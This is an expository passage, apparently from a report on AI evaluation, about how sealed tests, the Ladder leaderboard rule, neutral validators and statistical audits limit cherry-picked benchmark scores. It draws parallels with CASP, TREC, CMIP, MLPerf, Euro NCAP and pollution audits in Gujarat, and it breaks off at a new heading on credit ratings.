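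## Sealed tests and frozen submissions

A registered plan can't stop a developer from running a public benchmark privately first and then registering only the tests its model does well on. A sealed test prevents this by keeping the questions hidden until every entrant has committed to one version of its model. Developers can still practise on any other material.

### The five steps

The organisers choose the tasks and hide them. They then publish a hash of the task file, the same kind of short code that can prove a registered plan has not changed. Each entrant commits to a model version, called a frozen submission. The organisers run all the entries on one harness, then release the tasks, the scoring code and the results.

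| Step | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Organisers hide the tasks | A developer could train on them, or run them on fifty variants and enter the luckiest |
| Organisers publish a hash | They could replace a task after seeing that a favoured entrant had failed it |
| Entrants freeze their models | A developer could adjust its model as soon as the first questions came out |
| One harness runs every entry | Each developer could choose the prompts, tools and number of attempts that suit its own model |
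| Organisers release everything | Outsiders could not find a wrong answer in the key or check a score |

A developer can still test many variants before submitting one, but only on other questions, so any luck that helped the chosen variant there does not carry over to the sealed test. This works only if each developer is limited to one entry. A developer that submitted ten equally good entries to a sealed test of 500 questions could again expect its best score to be about 3 points too high.

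The hash proves that the organisers did not change the tasks, but not that they kept them secret.

### The LLM Olympiad

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) is the fullest proposal for a sealed test of language models. It suggests holding one at least once a year, alongside ordinary benchmarks. It includes a plan for a pilot but reports no results.

Many contests in language research already hide the answers, but they usually announce the type of task well in advance, so teams build systems for that task. The Olympiad would also hide the types of task, so entrants would not know whether their models would have to extract facts from reports, solve puzzles or do something else. To keep this fair, the organisers would publish a syllabus with the rules. Cruz and Aji's sample syllabus limits questions to 12,000 characters, answers to 1,000 characters and time to 30 seconds per question. The overall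 score is the plain average across tasks.

The tasks would come from a public call. Authors would have to explain how to score their task, where its data come from and what makes the data new. They normally could not enter a model in the same round. A committee would check the proposals for ambiguous questions, scoring loopholes and near copies of existing material.

Models and systems would compete on separate tracks. Entrants on the model track could not use outside tools. On the system track, a model could search documents or call other software, but only through a gateway run by the organisers, who would limit and record each call. This would avoid the kind of confusion that arose over GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

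The proposal also separates open-weight models, which the organisers can run on their own computers, from closed models, which they can reach only over the internet. The maker of a closed model would name the exact version and promise not to change it during the test. Cruz and Aji would list the results for closed models separately, as less certain.

The Olympiad's threat model assumes that entrants will exploit any ambiguity in the rules and that organisers will make mistakes. Because testing is centralised, one fault in the harness can affect every score. The organisers would therefore fix the rules for timeouts, retries and averaging in advance. If they found a fault during the test, they would disclose it, repair it and rerun every entry. Rerunning every entry matters because developers have most reason to look for faults that hurt their own models. OpenAI found the problems in the ARC-AGI-3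 harness after its own model did badly, and under the Olympiad's rule all its rivals would have benefited from the repair.

Sealing the tasks does not guarantee that they are new to the models, because a new question may closely resemble something online. Still, new questions make a measurable difference. Cruz and Aji cite a 2024 study in which researchers wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. For some families of models, accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. This supports hiding the questions, though the study did not test the whole procedure.

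### Predicting proteins blind

Biologists have used a sealed test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, CASP tests how well researchers can predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids.

According to the CASP website (CASP, 2026), laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to solve or have not yet made public. The organisers release the sequences, and research groups send in their predicted structures. Once the experimental structures are available, independent assessors compare the predictions with them. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets.

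CASP asks laboratories to block public access to any information about the structures it uses. A laboratory can also deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, which withholds it for about eight weeks. The answers come from experiments, so nobody has to write them, an advantage that a test of language models would usually lack. For some targets, even the organisers may not have the answer when they release the question.

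CASP's assessors can't compete in the parts of the contest they judge. They may introduce new metrics, which gives them some freedom to influence the rankings, but where possible CASP also scores predictions by the previous contest's criteria so readers can see the effect of the change.

In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 won CASP by a wide margin. CASP co-founder John Moult recalls in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that the result was "so close to the experimental limit, that it was just astonishing". DeepMind had not chosen the proteins, the rivals or the judges, and the program could not have memorised the structures because they were unpublished. Outsiders therefore did not have to trust DeepMind's own tests to conclude that the program worked on new proteins.

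They could not conclude that it worked on every problem in the field. *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (Randolph, 2026) reports that Moult called the prediction problem "largely solved" in 2020, but that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. Later contests revealed more of these limits. For complexes, which are groups of joined molecules, CASP describes an enormous improvement in 2022 and then signs of a plateau in 2024.

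The 2024 contest also tested claims that deep learning, the family of methods behind AlphaFold, had solved the problem of predicting DNA and RNA structures. Deep learning methods were usually no better than older ones, and both failed badly when no structure of a related molecule was known. A sealed question can therefore still be easy for a model that had access to similar examples. For 2026, CASP looked for more targets with no known related structures.

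Predictions for the 2026 CASP contest closed by 11 September, and the conference was due to open on 30 November. CASP's website names the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences as its sponsor. DeepMind has dissolved the AlphaFold team, but the AlphaFold database and prediction server remain available.

Mao and Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin won several first places in an international protein structure prediction competition. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising structure. This is a fair form of best-of-N because the system picks without seeing the answer, and picking well is part of the skill being tested.

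The list of wins shows that selective reporting is possible even after a sealed test. CASP released the protein complexes in two stages and withheld the number of copies of each protein until the second. The report gives the team's first places for complexes overall in stage one and in the two stages combined, but not its rank in stage two alone. Its first place for complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA was among automatic servers only. The omitted ranks may not be unflattering, and readers can check them because CASP publishes all the predictions and numerical results.

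### Central judging at TREC

Assessors can measure how closely a predicted protein matches the real one, but for many tasks, people have to judge the results. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since 1992, organises such judging for search systems. Cruz and Aji cite it as a precedent because it uses surprise topics and judges the results centrally.

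Each participant receives the same new topics and returns a ranked list of documents for each one. The collection may contain millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so assessors traditionally judge only the documents in a pool made by merging the top results from many entrants. If fifty systems each contribute 100 documents for a topic, the pool has at most 5,000, and usually far fewer because the systems find many of the same ones.

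Because entrants share the same judges, each judgement counts equally for every system that found the document. If entrants hired their own judges, a system could win because its judges were lenient. However, documents outside the pool normally count as irrelevant, so a system that did not enter the contest but is scored later gets no credit for good documents that all the original entrants missed.

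### How repeated feedback wears out a hidden test

Some contests hide the answers but let entrants submit many times and see a score each time. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, shows scores on part of the test data during the contest and uses the rest for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that the scores shown during the contest can become too high because each one reveals a little information about the hidden answers.

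An entrant can raise their score on a sealed test without a model. Suppose the test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. Random guesses score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The entrant submits many sets of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. On average, these agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. The entrant then takes the majority answer to each question, which combines these small advantages into a higher score.

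With *k* random submissions and *n* hidden answers, the combined submission scores roughly

Φ(√(*k*/(π*n*))),

where Φ is again the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For 400 submissions and 4,000 answers this is 57%. Picking the best of the 400 submissions would give only about 52.3%, so feedback can do much more damage when an entrant combines the results than when it simply picks the highest. On new questions, the combined submission would score 50%, because it contains no knowledge of anything except the test.

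A team that keeps every small change that raises its score and drops every one that lowers it is learning about the hidden answers in a similar way to someone who submits random guesses, though no serious developer does that.

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a sufficient margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. In the version they recommend for real contests, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. If an entrant's best score on the 4,000 questions is 82.0%, and on 10% of the questions one submission is right and the other wrong, the margin is about √(0.10/4,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The entrant would still see 82.0% after a new submission that scores 82.3%, but would see 82.7% after one that scores 82.7%.

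This defeats the attack because the entrant can no longer tell which random guesses were slightly better than average. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to achieve by luck. Blum and Hardt prove a limit on the Ladder's error that grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises the limit by at most about a quarter. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error that the attack can cause grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions while that error is still small, so the same increase would raise it about tenfold.

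In a simulated attack on 4,000 answers, the ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed small. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on judging photographs, and the rankings barely changed. Because this contest had shown little inflation to begin with, the result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but it doesn't show that the Ladder protects one. The changes in ranking were also too small to mean much, since only two of the submissions ranked second to tenth differed significantly from the first once Blum and Hardt allowed for the number of comparisons.

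An entrant can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest applying the rule to each rank on the leaderboard instead of each team, so that organizers don't need to know who owns which account.

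### What a ranking can establish

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt writes that model rankings on the most popular public benchmarks have held up surprisingly well, although the scores have not. By the reasoning above, these benchmarks should have become useless long ago, because researchers have tested on them thousands of times with the answers in plain view. Yet models that did better on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also tended to do better on other image datasets. When researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order.

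The Ladder may be part of the explanation. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the last one follow much the same rule on their own.

Hardt is less confident about language models. They are trained on huge collections of web text, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. His remedy, almost the opposite of sealing, is for testers to train every model on the same practice material before the test so that all of them are equally prepared. This requires enough access to train each model, which the makers of closed models may not give.

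He also warns that combining many tasks into one ranking makes the order more sensitive to irrelevant changes, such as adding a weak model to the comparison. A plain average of scores, as in the sample syllabus, avoids that problem because adding a model does not change the other models' averages. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with Hardt, introduces him as believing that AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

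### The costs of sealing a test

A single sealed test gives a noisy result. Cruz and Aji suggest 5 to 10 tasks for a pilot, with 100 to 500 questions each. That many questions can measure performance on each task fairly well, but 5 to 10 tasks are few to represent everything a model might do. Suppose model A is 3 points better than model B on average over all possible tasks, and its lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five randomly chosen tasks, the average lead has a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points, so B would win about a quarter of the time. With ten tasks, B would still win about 17% of the time. More questions per task would not reduce this error. Cruz and Aji recommend choosing tasks from different families of skills and treating per-task results as more important than the overall ranking.

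Organisers also need new tasks for each round, because developers can train on the old ones once they are released. CASP can rely on laboratories that would be solving structures anyway. The organisers of an Olympiad would have to persuade experts to write difficult tasks and keep them secret, and Cruz and Aji expect recruitment to be hard for an event without a reputation.

Developers may also skip a test they expect to do badly on. A company can usually tell from its own tests whether its model is ahead, so it can enter a strong model and hold back a weak one. The published ranking would then be accurate for the models in it but make companies that enter selectively look better than they should. Organisers can forbid entrants to withdraw after seeing their results, and can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement. They have less power over a closed model whose maker refuses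 to take part.

Keeping test questions secret can also hide errors in them. FrontierMath, a mathematics test funded by OpenAI, has several hundred unpublished problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The following month, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these make up 42% of the original problems, which systems-analysis.ru puts at 350. Epoch had completed the first 300 by February 2025, so some of the errors may have affected scores for more than a year.

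Outsiders can find such errors sooner when a test is public. Cruz and Aji describe how researchers corrected GSM8K, which changed the ranking of leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original test, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. Releasing the tasks after a sealed test allows the same check, though it may come after the press has reported the winner.

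Closed models are the hardest to test securely. The company runs the model on its own servers, so it could send the questions to a stronger model, add hidden tools or change the version during the test. A limit of 30 seconds per question would make it difficult for staff to answer the questions themselves, but would not prevent any of these changes. Cruz and Aji suggest asking some questions twice. If a model converts 3/4 to 75% the first time and 0.75% the second, the harness flags the inconsistency. The inconsistency might mean that the company changed the model partway through, or only that the model answers unpredictably. The check would not detect a switch made before the first question.

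The company's servers also receive every question, so a closed model's maker can keep a copy even if the organisers never publish the test. The test would then no longer be sealed if the organisers reused it on the company's next model. Cruz and Aji accept that a promise not to change a model is not a technical guarantee, and they make their strongest claims only for open-weight models that the organisers run themselves. Those claims don't cover the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which many customers most want to compare.

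## What a neutral validation body does

Each sealed contest happens once and covers only the models that developers enter. An independent validation body, which publishes results for many models together, can test models all year round. Once a model is on sale, the body can usually test it without asking the developer.

### The case for an outside tester

Developers gain from choosing favourable metrics because a high score at launch brings press coverage and customers, and leaving out a low one does them little harm if few readers notice.

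When a developer doesn't report a benchmark score, readers can't tell whether the score was bad or nobody ran the test. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers know a seller has some piece of information, they will take silence as a sign of the worst, so every seller whose news is better than the worst gains by revealing it. This argument fails for benchmarks because readers don't know which tests a developer ran.

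A neutral validation body takes the choice of tests and reported results away from the developer. It needs to have no stake in which model wins, choose the tests before seeing the scores, and publish every score, but it doesn't have to be more skilled or honest than the developer. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to defend its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It accepts that developers' reports might be cherry-picked, and adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which publish results "regardless of outcome". A fixed public list of tests also lets readers see which scores are missing and count the gaps against a developer.

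However, the validator prevents cherry-picking only in the choices it takes over from the developer. The developer still decides which variant to release and what to train it on. If the developer picks the variant that does best on the validator's public questions, the validator will publish an inflated score in good faith.

### Four kinds of validation

Validation bodies do four different jobs, which catch different faults.

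| Job | What the body does | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Inspects the code, settings and records behind a submitted score | Broken rules, arithmetic errors, invented scores | Tests the developer never submitted |
| Rerunning | Runs the same test on the released model | Lucky runs, unusual settings, a different model version | A favourable choice of test |
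| Testing on new material | Uses questions or datasets the developer did not choose | Favourable datasets, memorised answers | Weaknesses in work the new material does not cover |
| Collating | Puts every model's results in one format | Missing tests, outdated scores for rivals | Errors in the original scores |

Rerunning has mostly supported developers' scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI reports in a newsletter post that its own results match the scores in developers' announcements. In at least one case they did not: Anthropic claimed 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it could not trace the exact cause because testers often don't report their prompts. The general agreement is a reason to trust the scores developers publish, but it doesn't show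 whether they left others out.

### How large an audit has to be

Komiyama and Maehara turn testing on new material into a statistical test in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*. After a developer publishes its results, an inspector picks more datasets at random and runs the same comparison on them. If the developer did not select its datasets by their results, the two averages should be similar. With results scaled so that they have a standard deviation of one, the inspector calculates

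Z = (published mean − inspector's mean) / √(1/n_published + 1/n_inspector).

The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between two averages when neither is cherry-picked. Without selection, Z follows a standard normal distribution and exceeds 1.645 only 5% of the time, so an inspector who uses that threshold will wrongly accuse about one honest developer in 20.

Take the reporter who tried 20 datasets, found no real improvement and published the better ten, with an average of 0.77. The inspector's average should be about zero. With ten fresh datasets, the expected Z is

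0.77 / √(1/10 + 1/10) = 1.7,

and with 30 it is 2.1. The inspector's own average also varies by luck, so the chance of catching the reporter rises gradually.

| Fresh datasets | Expected Z | Chance of detecting the selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 30 | 2.1 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 99% |

An inspector who tests only as many datasets as the developer published would miss this selection almost half the time, so the inspector needs about three times that number. That is a lot of testing if each "dataset" is a whole benchmark. Artificial Analysis, one of the most active testers of language models, runs nine benchmarks for its main index and lists 14 additional evaluations, many of which measure different kinds of work.

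Publishing more results makes a developer's false claim more convincing to readers who trust it, but also much easier for an inspector to refute. If a developer publishes the better 50 of 100 results, for example, their average is about 0.79, and an audit of 50 fresh datasets would give an expected Z of about 4.

Komiyama and Maehara also propose a stricter standard for the original claim. The developer would have to show that its improvement exceeds a minimum such as 0.5, rather than just zero. With ten datasets, the published average would have to reach about 1.02, so the typical cherry-picked average of 0.77 would fail. In a simulation where the reporter published the best ten of 30 results, this minimum let the inspector detect the selection more than 90% of the time. They prove that when the audit is as large as the published set, the minimum needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

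The minimum reduces the chance of recognising real progress. An honest developer with a true improvement of 0.8 would pass about 24% of the time, compared with 81% under the ordinary test. This is still better than the conservative p-value, under which the same developer would pass 10% of the time or less.

These figures assume that the inspector knows how much results vary between datasets. Selection is harder to detect when the inspector has to estimate that variation. False claims also become easier to make, because hand-picked results vary less than a random sample would and so look more reliable.

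The fresh datasets also have to match the claim. If a developer claims an improvement only on small datasets and the inspector tests large ones, Z may be high only because the method works less well on large datasets. When the match is good, the inspector's average is useful even if Z is too low to prove selection, because it is an unbiased estimate of the improvement. With 30 datasets, its standard error is only 0.18.

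### Climate models

Climate modellers use the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) to compare programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans and other parts of the climate. Dunne (2025) describes it as a community effort that makes simulations from many models available through shared infrastructure. CMIP defines the experiments and the inputs, such as past levels of greenhouse gases. Each modelling centre runs its own model, converts the output to a common format and publishes it in a shared archive, where other researchers can score it.

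CMIP therefore mainly collates results. The centres choose which version of their model to submit and how to adjust it beforehand, but not which of the basic experiments to publish. The current seventh phase has a mandatory core and an optional set of experiments meant to inform upcoming policy assessments (CMIP, 2025).

Optional experiments leave large gaps. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of basic physical tests to 60 models from CMIP's sixth phase. Only seven had published all the output the tests required, and only 12 had run the experiment that isolates the effect of airborne particles. The centres may have been saving computing time, but a developer could use the same freedom to hide a weakness.

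ClimateBench v2.0, a plan published in October 2026, would score conventional and machine-learning climate models by the same rules. Submitters would provide their output on a common grid, along with a model card that lists the training data and how they adjusted the model. For the main experiments, they would submit at least three runs and preferably ten, and the score would depend on all of them, so one lucky run would count for less. Central software would calculate the scores.

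A model would first have to pass tests of basic physics, such as whether its energy budget balances. It would then receive separate scores for quantities such as temperature, rainfall and sea ice. Each score has the form

S = 1 − (model's error / error of the median CMIP6 model),

so a perfect model scores 1 and one that matches the median scores 0. In a trial on existing models, scores for global temperature ranged from −2.6 to 0.7, which means that the worst model's error was 3.6 times the median and the best model's was 0.3 times.

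Watson-Parris and colleagues do not combine these scores into a ranking, and their trial gives a good reason not to. NorESM2-LM did best on changes over time, while NorESM2-MM and CESM2 did best on geographical patterns. If the scores had been combined, a centre with any of these models could have argued for the ranking that put its own model first.

The plan reserves all observations from 2015 onwards for testing, but most of these are already public. Submitters must declare that they did not use them, and the organisers would have trouble proving that a declaration was false. Future observations are a stronger safeguard because no developer can train on them. Watson-Parris and colleagues plan to change a fraction of the observational tests each year as new data arrive, number each version of the benchmark and publish the reasons for every change.

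### Computer hardware and cars

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLPerf mainly checks results that companies produce on their own machines and submit with their code and records. In the closed division, companies must all use an equivalent model, so that differences in results come from the computers and the software that drives them. The open division lets them change the model, and MLPerf lists those results separately.

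MLPerf entrants review one another's submissions before publication and can object if they find a broken rule. Rivals are well placed to do this, since they understand the technology and want to find faults. To limit the benefit of a lucky run in the training tests, each entrant has to run the test a set number of times, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. The review can show that each published result followed the rules, but a company can still choose to enter only the tests that suit its machines.

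The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) controls more of the process. It chooses the crash tests, commissions laboratories to run them and gives each car up to five stars. It also chooses and obtains the cars, for example by buying them anonymously from dealers, so that a manufacturer can't send a specially strengthened one. An AI tester can similarly use an ordinary customer account. If Arena had tested Llama 4 Maverick this way, it would have scored the version that people could download.

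Euro NCAP has also used a practical form of the inspector's audit. To assess how badly a car's front would injure a pedestrian's head, it needs results for a large grid of locations on the bonnet and windscreen. Testing them all would be expensive, so the manufacturer predicts the results and Euro NCAP tests a random sample. It then multiplies the manufacturer's predicted total by the ratio of measured to predicted scores in the sample. If the sampled locations were predicted to earn 10 points in total and earned 9, the ratio would be 0.9. On average, a manufacturer therefore gains nothing by exaggerating everywhere.

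An outside tester can also retest a product when its maker would prefer that it didn't. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. The tests had become much harder while the car had changed little, so the two ratings were not comparable, but buyers in 2017 needed the newer one.

### Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI

Artificial Analysis tests language models itself and combines the results in its Intelligence Index. The current version, 5.0.1, dates from November 2026. According to its methodology page, the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general abilities. Each category contains two or three tests, and no test counts for more than 15% of the total.

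Artificial Analysis gives all models the same prompts and scores them by the same criteria. It generally uses a model's average result per attempt instead of the best of several. It runs some tests once and others up to five times. It tries a failing request up to 30 times and does not publish results that persistent failures have distorted.

Repeating a test reduces the noise from a model's answers but not from the choice of questions. CritPt, a physics test worth 10% of the index, has only 40 problems in the version used. For a model that scores 50%, the choice of problems alone could contribute a standard error of about 8 points on CritPt, or 0.8 points on the index. Part of that error would affect all the models equally.

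Some answers need a judge. In AA-Briefcase, models complete business projects using large collections of files, and three language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the grading. Artificial Analysis uses several judges to reduce bias towards models from a judge's own family. This makes it harder for any one of the three companies to benefit from that bias, but companies with no model on the panel, such as Meta, could still be at a disadvantage.

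Epoch AI lists 59 benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. It runs 13 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, most of which are older tests such as MMLU. The index covers 264 models and excludes any with fewer than four scores. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models tested on it, so it can compare models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

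For its own tests, Epoch AI uses the same software for every model and describes the settings. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, shows the standard error and publishes most of the models' answers, so readers can check how the software graded them. It withholds the rest for copyright reasons or to keep the questions secret. For outside scores, it links to the source but can't vouch for the details in the same way.

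One of the index's rules reintroduces a small winner's curse. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest, because Epoch AI wants to measure the most the model can do. Compared with a model tested once, a model tested at five equally good settings would gain about 1.2 times the part of the standard error that differs between settings.

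### Who chooses the tests and weights

A validation body has to make the choices it takes away from developers, such as how much weight to give each category of test. Raschka, who compares models in an online gallery, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26.0 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Its category scores were 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general abilities, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other categories for 20% each, the model would score 29.0. If science counted for 40% instead, it would score 23.4.

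Publishing the components lets readers apply their own weights. A company that wants a model for office work can look at the 40.6 and ignore the physics problems. Developers also get more results to choose from, and each can advertise the category in which it came first, but anyone can check the full table.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a profile of eight qualities, including capability, safety and fairness, without a default total. Anyone who needs a total for a particular decision should declare and justify the weights before scoring. The framework also sets limits that an average can't override. For instance, a system that takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases gets the lowest safety rating, whatever its other safety scores. The framework still needs testing in practice.

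Validators also change their tests. Of the nine tests in the current Intelligence Index, five are additions since January 2026, and the other four are revised versions of tests in January's index. Some of these changes had good reasons. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced two tests in June, it explained that the new ones had more realistic tasks and separated the leading models better. But a validator usually knows how the leading models perform when it makes such a decision, just as OpenAI did when it dropped SWE-bench Verified.

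Version numbers prevent some of the resulting confusion. VentureBeat reported that the best models scored 50 or below on version 4.0 of the index, compared with 73 on the previous version. A reader who compared those figures without the version numbers would think AI had become worse. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) made a smaller revision, replacing some of the models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly although the rankings stayed largely the same. A validator could make its larger changes easier to judge by announcing them in advance and publishing both versions for a few months.

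### When an index becomes the target

Developers can train for a validator's tests as easily as for any others, and a well-known index gives them a stronger reason to do so. Epoch AI acknowledges that this could make its index overestimate some models. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that raising scores is expensive but well understood, while knowing which scores are worth raising is much harder.

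Car makers have had the same incentive. In 2016, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety took seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings in its driver's-side front-corner crash test and repeated the test on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened the driver's side, which the institute had been testing.

The institute found this by adding a test that manufacturers had not prepared for. Language model testers can do the same by changing their tests and keeping some private. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses 657 unpublished tasks in AutomationBench-AA, its test of office software. Frequent changes make long-term comparisons harder, which is a reason to keep a few old tests alongside the new ones.

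Publishing the components also helps here. If a model rises sharply on the tests in an index but not on similar tests outside it, readers have reason to suspect that the developer trained for the index. Watson-Parris and colleagues hope that separate scores will make such trade-offs visible. But they also want automated systems to use ClimateBench as a target when developing new climate models. Software that can try thousands of versions could fit a model to the public tests much faster than a human team could, which would make unseen observations even more important.

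### One harness for every model

A common harness prevents developers from choosing their own settings, but it may suit some models better than others. Epoch AI's newsletter post reports that changing only the software around a model altered scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Prompts mattered less on GPQA Diamond, where an open OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures. Chance could explain that range on a test of 198 questions.

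The way a tester connects to a model can matter just as much. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models returned empty or shortened answers. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosts, did not pass the correct reasoning effort setting to another host, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A validator that missed these faults would blame the model for them.

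Custom software for each model would avoid some of these problems, but testers could keep adjusting it until the score rose. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and the best available products for finding out what AI can do. Publishing both results, as ARC Prize does for ARC-AGI-3, lets readers see how much the harness affects the score. A developer that thinks a validator has treated its model unfairly can then point to a particular setting, and others can check whether changing it also helps rival models.

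### Speed and the use of several validators

Central bodies can be slow. CMIP has traditionally worked in phases that last years, which would be too slow for language models that may have successors within months. Dunne describes a shift towards more continuous support. *Rapid Evaluation Framework* (Hoffman, Hassler and Swaminathan, 2026) presents software to speed up the assessment of CMIP7 models. The software automatically runs a standard set of evaluations as soon as a centre publishes its data, so nobody has to wait for a separate research project.

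Testing quickly can also make scores less reliable. Epoch AI found that hosts made more mistakes with a newer model than with established ones, so a score from launch week may be too low because of errors that later disappear. Validators can publish an early score if they label it provisional, give the date and model version, and keep the old figure visible when they correct it. Expensive tests may still take longer. Epoch AI relies on other organisations for some benchmarks because it could not afford to run them all.

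Several validators can divide this work and catch one another's mistakes. If one finds a much lower score than the others, its harness or connection to the model may be at fault. Agreement between validators is less informative when they use the same tests. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI both use versions of Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, so errors or leaked answers in those tests could mislead both.

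More validators also give developers more rankings to choose from. Suppose two models are equally good and three validators test them independently, with no ties. The chance that at least one validator puts a given model ahead is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, so its developer will usually have a favourable ranking to quote. Readers need to see all three rankings together, preferably in a table that none of the developers compiled.

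## Who pays the validator and what it may see

Developers can easily give an outside validator the money and access it needs, but they can also hire someone else next time or close their internal records again. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked for two years with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify any that filed false reports. But plants paid an average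 of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the others and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

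Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because they would attract less attention than a very clean result. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

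Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found the same improvement, so the new system did not work just by attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment's main limit is that the researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and back-checks would help less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to be hired again. An AI company that copied only the common pool could not expect an 80% improvement.

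Back-checks can be a strong deterrent even when they cover a small share of the work. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them checked. Benchmark scores suit back-checks because a second tester can rerun the same model on the same questions. A judgement about whether a model is safe to release is harder to back-check because there is no second reading to compare it with.

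### Credit ratings and shopping for a verdict

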